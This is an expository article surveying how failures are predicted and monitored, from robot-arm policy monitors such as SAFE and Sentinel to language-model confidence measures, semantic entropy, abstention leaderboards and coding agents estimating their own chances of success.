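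The planner keeps a failure probability for each stretch and updates it with every new observation. It works with log odds, the logarithm of the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

new log odds = log odds from the latest observation + previous log odds − starting log odds

Suppose a stretch starts with a 5% chance of failure, and an image from the first trip raises the estimate to 30%. If an image from the second trip also gives 30% on its own, the estimate rises to 78%, because the formula treats the two images as independent evidence that the risk is well above 5%. Two images of the same shiny floor are not independent, so repeated trips could make the estimate overconfident. Even so, the approach cut navigation failures by more than 80% compared with planners that did not predict perception errors. The evidence came mainly from simulation, with further tests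 on a real robot.

### Robots that follow instructions

Since about 2023, much of the research on robot monitors has moved to vision-language-action models. These are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and output movements for a robot arm. They can attempt tasks they weren't trained on, but they often fail. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that success rates fall from 80–90% on familiar tasks to 30–60% on unfamiliar ones.

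Robot failures develop over time. A robot may grasp a pot correctly, drop it halfway to the stove and then carry on with an empty gripper. The monitor has to watch the whole run and raise an alarm while someone can still stop the robot.

Many of these models make plans that overlap. A model might output the next ten movements, carry out the first five, then look again and output ten more. Movements six to ten of the old plan then cover the same moments as movements one to five of the new one, and in a smooth run the two roughly agree. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) proposed that large disagreements tend to come before failures. Because the plans are partly random, a single pair can differ by chance, so the method samples many plans at each step and compares them statistically with those from the step before.

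A failing robot can be perfectly consistent, for example if it has stopped moving. The full monitor, Sentinel, therefore also uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check whether a video of the run shows progress on the task. This model is slow, but a stalled robot usually needs less urgent attention than one that is thrashing about. Sentinel needs only some successful runs and a description of the task, not examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that Sentinel detected over 97% of previously unknown failures in simulated and real tasks.

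Sampling many plans from a large model takes a lot of computation. The original tests of the consistency check sampled 256 plans at each step. Gu and colleagues found that sampling even ten made the vision-language-action model π0 run 1.5 times slower and another, π0-FAST, 2.2 times slower.

### SAFE

SAFE avoids the extra sampling by using values that the robot's model has already computed. At each step, it takes the values in the model's last layer, just before the model converts them into movements, and condenses them into one list. A small network, a probe like those researchers use on language models, then turns the list into a failure score in less than a millisecond.

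Gu and colleagues tried two scoring networks. The simpler one judges each step separately, gives it a value between 0 and 1, and adds up the values so far:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here eₜ is the list of numbers at step t, g is the small network, and σ converts its output to a value between 0 and 1. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The researchers trained the network to give high scores at every step of a failed run and low scores at every step of a successful one, so they needed only the outcome of each run.

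Because the simpler score is a running total, it rises even in a good run, and a fixed threshold would either miss early trouble or raise false alarms later. SAFE uses a threshold that changes over time, which it sets with a form of conformal prediction:

1. Take successful runs that the network did not train on. From some of them, calculate the average score at each step and the typical spread around it.
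2. In each of the others, find the step at which the score was furthest above average, measured in units of that spread, and record the size of this excess.
3. Choose a multiple h that all but a small share α of these runs stay below.
4. During a new run, raise an alarm if the score at any step exceeds the average plus h times the spread.

If the average score at step 50 is 4, the spread is 1 and h is 1.5, the alarm sounds when the score exceeds 5.5. The method uses each run's worst moment, so α limits the chance of a false alarm over the entire run. A threshold that allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at every step would produce false alarms in far more than 5% of runs that last hundreds of steps.

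The researchers tested SAFE in four simulated settings and on a real robot arm. In each, they trained it on some tasks and held out others. In one simulator, successful runs stopped when the robot finished, but failed runs always continued to the time limit, so a monitor could have scored perfectly by measuring elapsed time. The researchers therefore cut all runs of each task to the same length before comparing them.

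The table gives AUROCs for the simpler version, and for the best competing method on the unseen tasks. OpenVLA is another vision-language-action model.

| Setting | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Best competitor, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, simulated | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Reproduction of π0, simulated | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
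| π0-FAST, real robot arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In simulation, SAFE averaged 0.81 on seen tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones. The best score based on token probabilities, which measure how sure the model was of each piece of its output, averaged only 0.62 on unseen tasks. That score exists for only two of the four simulated settings because the others use models that don't produce tokens. SAFE still has a large lead on those two, where it averaged 0.77. Its lead is much smaller over a simple measure of how close the model's internal states are to those from past failures and successes, which averaged 0.74 on unseen tasks and doesn't require training a network.

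The results on the real robot were less encouraging. SAFE's AUROC fell from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones, which is poor on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, and no competing method did better. Gu and colleagues suggest that the 13 real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. On unseen tasks, SAFE also exceeded its limit on false alarms in three of the five settings, because the successful runs used to set the threshold came from different tasks.

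### What the 2026 monitors changed

SAFE's training labels are crude. If a robot works properly for 180 steps and drops a cup at step 181, the labels mark all 180 good steps as failure. Two monitors from 2026 are designed to detect when a run starts to go wrong.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, still use only the outcome of each run, but make the weaker assumption that a failed run contains at least one bad moment. They train the monitor so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful run, which lets the monitor learn which moment was bad. A second part of the training finds the sharpest rise in the score within each failed run, treats that point as the start of the failure, and pushes scores up after it and down before it.

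The next table shows balanced accuracy on unseen tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. The model π0.5 is a later version of π0.

| Setting | SAFE, simpler version | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| π0, simulated | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.64 | 0.71 |
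| π0.5, real robot, cube tasks | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen tasks | 0.88 | 0.97 |

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) had people mark when a failure began. Because this is slow, they did it for only 15% of the training runs. They first trained the monitor on rough warning signs from the robot's movements, such as inconsistent plans and very small or very large motions. They then had people label the runs about which this first monitor was least certain.

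The rough signs were not enough by themselves. They gave an AUROC of 0.30 for π0 on unseen tasks, which is worse than guessing, and the labels raised it to 0.82. π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which can look smooth and consistent. The final AUROC for π0-FAST was 0.83. The two versions of the monitor reached only 0.50 and 0.56 for OpenVLA, which tends to freeze, so even the better one could hardly separate failed runs from successful ones.

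Ma and colleagues also ran SAFE on OpenVLA. SAFE's simpler version scored 0.55 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.73 in the original test by Gu and colleagues. Ma and colleagues trained it on three tasks and tested it on seven, whereas Gu and colleagues trained it on seven and tested it on three. The experiments may differ in other ways, but a monitor probably needs examples from many tasks before it can handle new ones.

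Another 2026 monitor does without failures altogether. In Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, the monitor learns what the robot model's internal states look like on the model's own training data, and raises an alarm when they become unusual. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the current list of internal values, μ is the average list in the training data, and Σ describes how the values normally vary together. With a single value, d is just the number of standard deviations from the average. The monitor also checks whether successive plans agree, using one plan per step instead of many, and it raises an alarm if either test gives a high enough score. The whole procedure slows the robot's model by only 1–2%.

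The two tests tend to catch different failures. The comparison of plans works well when the robot makes jerky movements, and the internal distance works better when it repeats an action endlessly. But combining them can lower precision. On a kitchen task with π0.5, average precision across thresholds was 0.99 for the plan comparison and 0.74 for the combined monitor. Both tests can also miss failures in which the robot moves smoothly but does the wrong thing, for instance by stopping early or ignoring part of the instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on the monitor alone for safety around people.

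### How early the alarms come

In one simulated test, SAFE flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these alarms must have been based on the starting scene and the instruction. That makes them close to an estimate, made in advance, of whether the robot can do the task.

On average, FailureSpot raised its alarm before the average time at which people judged that the failure had begun. This result uses the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the test tasks, which an operator would not know in advance. The average could also combine alarms that came much too early with others that came too late.

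Park and colleagues score Hide-and-Seek on balanced accuracy and on a version that gives less credit to later alarms, so the average alarm time can be estimated from the difference between the two. That difference is half the share of failures caught, multiplied by the average alarm time as a fraction of the run. For OpenVLA on unseen tasks it is 0.834 − 0.663 = 0.171, so the share caught times the average alarm time is 0.342. A balanced accuracy of 0.834 means that the monitor caught at least 67% of failures, so the average alarm came between 34% and 51% of the way through the run. Failures began about 40% of the way through, according to annotations by the language model GPT-5.2. The typical alarm therefore came at around the time the failure began, which is early enough to stop a robot from making things worse but often too late to prevent the first mistake.

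### Failures become scarce

A monitor learns from examples of failure, and better systems produce fewer of them. For the real-robot test of SAFE, Gu and colleagues collected 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, or 390 in all. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time would fail that often in about 975 runs. It would take 39,000 runs at a 99% success rate and 390,000 at 99.9%. The researchers also excluded one simulated task, picking up a drink can, because the robot succeeded 98% of the time and produced too few failures to study.

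A monitor is also hard to test when failures are rare. If it catches all ten failures in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for error rates. The base-rate problem also gets worse as failures become rarer.

Serious navigation failures are too rare to train a large network directly on camera images, a problem Rabiee and colleagues partly avoid by training in two stages. They first train a network to predict small errors in judging distance, which are common and which a depth camera can label automatically. They then use the few serious failures to learn which of those errors matter. The method can only help with failures that begin in perception. A robot that correctly detects a staircase but still drives down it would need a different monitor.

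Monitors such as Sentinel and VLA-FAIL learn only from normal behaviour, so developers don't need failures to train them, though they still need some to measure how many the monitors catch. The method relies on failures looking unusual. Gu and colleagues object that this assumption is too strict for a general-purpose robot, which will often meet new tasks and succeed at them.

### Shared blind spots

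A monitor can fail on the same inputs as the system it watches, especially if both learned from the same data. Rahman and colleagues used the same Belgian images to train the sign detector and its monitor. If a type of temporary sign was missing from those images, the detector might overlook it, and the monitor would have had no example of that mistake to learn from.

Ordinary testing can overstate how many errors a monitor catches. Suppose a detector misses 100 signs on real roads, 80 of familiar types and 20 of a type missing from the training data. The monitor catches 90% of the misses on familiar types and none of the others, or 72% overall. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, they contain only familiar types, and the monitor appears to catch 90%.

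Training both models on the same images also gives the monitor an unrepresentative sample of mistakes, because a system usually makes fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones, and the mistakes may be of a different kind. Engineers can avoid this by collecting the system's errors on new images, but that doesn't help if the new images lack the same kinds of sign as the training images.

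The labels can also miss failures. The drone's monitor was trained with the stereo camera's output as the truth. When the stereo camera and the drone's software made the same mistake, such as overlooking a thin branch, the label would have been "correct", and the monitor would have learned to treat similar images as safe.

A monitor trained on data that has little to do with the robot, such as the vision-language model in Sentinel, should share fewer of these gaps. But such a monitor can be less accurate and much slower. Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that watched the same OpenVLA runs. The vision-language model had a balanced accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek, and took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with a thousandth of a second. The test may have been harsh on the vision-language model, since a whole run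 counted as a failure if the model classified any single frame as one.

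## Asking a language model for its confidence and comparing its answers

A user can ask a language model how sure it is, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Both methods are simpler than monitoring a robot, because a robot's monitor has to learn from records of that robot's runs. Most studies of these methods use questions with one short answer that is either right or wrong, such as trivia or exam questions. The outcome of a longer task, such as repairing a large program, is harder to predict because it depends on many steps.

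### Four signals

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote the novel *Romola*, and it correctly answers "George Eliot". The confidence score that takes the least computation is the probability of the answer's tokens. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If "George" had a probability of 0.80 and "Eliot" had 0.95, the answer's probability was 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Long answers get low products simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is √0.76, or about 0.87, for this two-token answer.

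Token probability reflects wording as well as fact. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so a model may put all its probability on one author but still split it among "George Eliot", "Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans".

A researcher can avoid this problem by showing the model its answer and asking whether that answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) call the resulting probability P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt repeats the question, adds "Proposed Answer: George Eliot", and offers two replies, (A) True and (B) False. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20, with the rest going to other tokens, P(True) is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20), or 75%.

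P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is an estimate, made before a model answers a question, of how likely it is to answer correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the target for that question was 20/30, or 67%. They added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict these targets. They also tried simply asking the model, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", but saw no major gains from it in early experiments.

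A user can ask a model to state its confidence with a prompt such as "Answer the question, then give the probability that your answer is right." The model might reply "George Eliot, 90%". This method requires only text, so it works with any chatbot, including those whose makers keep token probabilities secret. But the model generates "90%" in the same way as any other text, so the figure may not match its token probabilities or how often it is right when it states 90%.

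### Early results on P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested models with 0.8 billion to 52 billion parameters. Most had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the larger models' probabilities were well calibrated. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

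For P(True), the models judged their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, programming tasks and passages with the last word missing. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for programs and worked solutions than for short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap was wider for larger models.

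Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones. A model may be especially bad at spotting its own mistakes, because they are the wrong answers it rates as plausible.

The next table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK). A question counted as known if more than half of the model's 30 answers were right.

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
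|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last word | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The trivia-trained version was somewhat able to rank other kinds of questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were often badly wrong. When the task was to supply a missing word, it gave low estimates to nearly everything. Its Brier score there was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

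P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what the model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's, which suggests that general difficulty accounts for much of the score.

They also looked briefly at models tuned with human feedback, the process that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuning made the models' probabilities far too extreme. Softening the probabilities with temperature scaling (T = 2.5) largely repaired the calibration on three tests.

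### The first studies of stated confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic questions. They trained it on addition and subtraction and tested it on other kinds of question. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a number below 600, its stated confidence had an average squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for giving the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, its error was 0.16, no better than the 0.15 for giving the same confidence every time.

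Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chatbots could state their confidence without special training. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, among others, on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probability, often cutting the calibration error by about half. Calibration improved further when the models gave several possible answers before stating their confidence.

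Results were less encouraging when researchers measured discrimination. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. GPT-4, the best of the models they tested, had an average AUROC of only about 0.63. Methods that used token probabilities did only slightly better, in one comparison reaching 0.61 against 0.52 for stated confidence. Both studies can be right, since good calibration doesn't require good discrimination.

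### Stated confidence in newer models

Many later models still stated high, nearly constant confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* covers 2,487 questions from US medical exams. The typical stated confidence ranged from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5, and every model's stated confidence stayed above 80% whether its answer was right or wrong. Token probabilities were more useful because nearly all the probability tended to be on one option when a model was right, but was often spread over several when it was wrong.

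Withholding low-confidence answers would have stopped few of the errors that three models made on a Chinese nursing exam. According to *Performance of the Large Language Models*, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 67 of its 71 wrong answers, so withholding every answer rated below 8 would have stopped only four errors. The same threshold would have stopped two of 32 errors by Gemini 2.0 Pro and two of 35 by DeepSeek V3. Small models are no better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

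*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models by Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. On questions with four options, that baseline would state 25% every time and score 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. A model that is right 75% of the time but always states 100% would score 0.25.

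The order in which a model is asked for its confidence and its answer affects its confidence ratings. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested a method that asks for the model's confidence on a question first, then for the answer in a separate prompt. On MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this significantly reduced overconfidence and made the ratings respond to difficulty more like people's ratings do. The reason may be that the ratings aren't biased by an answer the model has already given.

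A model's advance estimates can be somewhat informative even on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (a branch of mathematics) that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model then gave a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, it tried to settle the remaining 87. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.71. This is a fair result given that the model had already left out the problems it rated least promising, since similar cases are harder to rank.

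### Chatbots compared with people

People are also often overconfident, so in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to people and to free chatbots. In three of their studies, both predicted the results of American football games and Oscar winners, guessed what quick sketches depicted, and gave a confidence for each answer. The table shows the AUROCs. Google's chatbot was called Bard during the first study and Gemini after that.

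| Task | People | ChatGPT | Google's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Oscar winners | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Sketches | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The figures for people pool everyone's answers, which puts people at a disadvantage because one person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%. When Cash and colleagues instead calculated an AUROC for each person and averaged the results, people scored 0.62, 0.68 and 0.83. ChatGPT scored 0.61, 0.79 and 0.77 by the same method, so neither was consistently better.

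A clearer difference appeared in the sketch game. Before the main round of 20 sketches, participants also estimated how many they would get right, and afterward they estimated how many they had got right.

| | Sketches guessed correctly | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

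People's estimates improved after playing, whereas both chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini got fewer than one in 20 sketches right on average, then estimated that it had got 14 right. Its confidence in single guesses still had an AUROC of 0.74, although that figure is rough because only about 28 of the 600 guesses were correct.

These chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may compare differently with people. But the results show that a person's sense of how a task went and a chatbot's later estimate can move in opposite directions.

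### How a model checks and changes its answers

If a model's confidence is informative, the model might use it to find and correct its own mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. It then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. It always chose its most probable reply, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

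Stated confidence and token probability predicted about equally well whether the first answer was right, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. When Gemma judged its own answers, it accepted 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy was 75.5%, so for every 1,000 questions it rejected about 93 answers, of which about 78 were wrong, and accepted the other 167 wrong answers.

Gemma's strong bias towards accepting its answers was part of the problem. Signal detection theory separates a judge's bias from the ability to tell two groups apart, in this case right and wrong answers. It usually assumes that the evidence for each group follows a bell curve and that the two curves have the same width. Under these assumptions, an unbiased threshold would lead Gemma to reject about 80% of its wrong answers and about 20% of its right ones. Per 1,000 questions, it would reject about 195 wrong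 answers and about 150 right ones, which is worthwhile only if rejecting an answer does little harm.

Gemma was better at detecting wrong answers that the researchers had planted, even plausible ones, than at detecting its own. A planted error may be on a question the model knows the answer to, whereas its own errors tend to be on questions where its knowledge is missing or wrong, which also makes them hard for it to recognise.

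Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Only about a third of these changes produced a right answer, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Kumaran and colleagues then looked for the source of the judgement in Gemma's internal states. Some of the same researchers had previously found a confidence signal at the line break just after the answer. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its internal state at that point can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later request to check the answer. The researchers trained a probe on this state to predict whether Gemma would accept or reject its answer.

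Among wrong answers, the probe's AUROC for predicting Gemma's verdict was 0.96. The best combination of outward signals, which included stated confidence and token probability, reached 0.72, and token probability alone was no better than chance. Gemma's verdict was mistaken for 68% of the wrong answers, so these figures don't show that the probe could find the errors that Gemma accepted.

To test whether Gemma used this signal, the researchers replaced the answer in its input with meaningless averages, which almost eliminated its ability to detect errors. Restoring the original internal state at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability, so the signal can influence the judgement. Removing only the state at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

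Gemma's internal state also contained a little information about which errors it could correct. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, outward signals could not predict whether the new answer would be right, but the probe could do so weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61. For a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.57 for outward signals. A system could use such a probe to request a second attempt only where one is likely to help, although with an AUROC of 0.61 it would often choose badly.

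### Semantic entropy

A different approach is to ask the same question several times. If a model doesn't know an answer and makes one up, it will often make up a different one each time. Counting different strings of words would exaggerate the disagreement, because "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

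1. Ask the model the question several times, for example ten, with random sampling switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, a measure of how spread out they are.

If pᵢ is the share of group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

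Suppose six of ten answers to the question about *Romola* mean George Eliot, three mean Charlotte Brontë and one means Jane Austen. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. Ten answers with different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Grouping answers by meaning makes a large difference to the entropy. If the six answers that mean George Eliot are three of "George Eliot", two of "Mary Ann Evans" and one of "Eliot", the entropy without grouping is about 1.50 instead of 0.90. Most of that increase comes from the author having several names, rather than from doubt about who wrote the book.

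Now suppose the model gives the same wrong answer, Charlotte Brontë, all ten times. All the answers fall into one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers also give 0, so the method cannot distinguish the two cases. A model may repeat an error because its training text contained it, or because it has learned a faulty rule. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

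Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. If a model is asked to name any number from 1 to 100 that isn't prime, it could give ten different right answers and reach the maximum entropy. The score is also calculated for the question rather than for each answer, so in the 6, 3 and 1 example it is 0.90 whether the system shows the user George Eliot or Jane Austen. The share of samples that agree with the chosen answer, 60% for Eliot and 10% for Austen, would distinguish the two answers.

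Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of six models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedical questions and mathematics problems. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for P(True). The models had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and are now several generations old. Stronger models may make fewer arbitrary errors, in which case a larger share of their errors would be repeated ones, which the method can't detect.

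Comparing answers requires extra computation, mainly to generate them. Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, which matters a great deal for models that write long reasoning before they reply. Grouping the answers adds more computation, because ten answers form 45 pairs and checking each pair in both directions can take 90 checks. Comparing each new answer with just one member of each existing group reduces this to 18 checks when all ten agree. Asking the model to state its confidence adds only a few tokens.

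### Answering instead of declining

Confidence can show in behaviour as well as in words. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) describes experiments in which rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in their decision. The corresponding behaviour for a language model is to answer when it is likely to be right and decline when it isn't.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the current version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate":

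hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, answers 60 wrongly and declines 40, its rate is 60%, though only 6% of its replies are wrong.

The table shows rates from autumn 2026. The first two come from the same page as the formula, the third from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the last two from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

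| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores show roughly what each model did with every 1,000 questions:

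| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 586 | 46 | 368 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 173 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave 67 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 127 more wrong ones. By the logic of Chow's rule, the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Claude, while someone who has to act on them unchecked might prefer Gemini.

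A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, or that it can predict which ones it will get right. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on an earlier version of the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A high rate doesn't prove that a model disregards its own uncertainty, either. The net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model with a 60% chance of being right on every question should therefore answer them all, even though it would be wrong 40% of the time and have a hallucination rate of 100%.

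Leading models' overall scores on this test have improved. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0. By October 2026 the top score was 54, on a newer version in which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

The willingness to decline can change sharply from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November comes from the newer set of questions, so it may not mean that the model guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did. The fall from 92% to 51% could mean that the newer model is better at recognising which questions it will get wrong, or just that it declines more often. Distinguishing the two would require a confidence score and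 an attempted answer for every question, including those the model declined.

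## Predicting success on long coding tasks

A coding agent may read dozens of files, edit several and run tests before it submits a fix for a bug in a large program. A prediction made before it starts must account for all these steps. Small errors in estimating the chance of success at each step compound. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent steps, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing them all. A forecaster who estimated 98% per step would predict 67%.

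The steps of a real coding task build on one another, so an early error can spoil later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten recent coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests on real software projects and ran hidden tests after each request. A request failed about twice as often when the code it built on contained an undetected mistake. The agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the failing tests, depending on the model.

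An agent can also change direction. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult research questions using web searches and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through a run, this confidence had an AUROC of about 0.60, compared with 0.85 at the last step. In one run, a model's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, even though the fourth combined clues from the earlier ones and led it to the right person. The model finished at 95% confidence. The early estimates concerned searches that it later abandoned.

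### Estimates before writing a short program

Barkan and colleagues began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that each require writing one Python function. They had a model read each task and estimate its percentage chance of solving it in a single attempt, after telling it that a later failure would have very serious consequences. In a separate conversation, the model wrote the function, and they ran tests to check whether it worked. The estimates resemble Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), except that nobody had trained the models to make them.

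The models, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, all predicted more successes than they achieved. Most did better than chance at ranking the tasks they would complete above those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

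### The nine-contract game

In the second experiment, the models had to act on their estimates. Each model played a contractor who received nine offers in a row. An accepted contract paid $1 if the model wrote a working Python function and cost it $1 if the function was faulty. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and saw the result if it had accepted. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

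Barkan and colleagues made half the contracts solvable. For most of the models, they drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and built all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable ones and earn an average of $4.50 per sequence.

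Only some models learned from their failures. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it earned more by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at ranking tasks by their chance of success. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed close to zero. Even at the ninth offer, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above the true rate of 50%.

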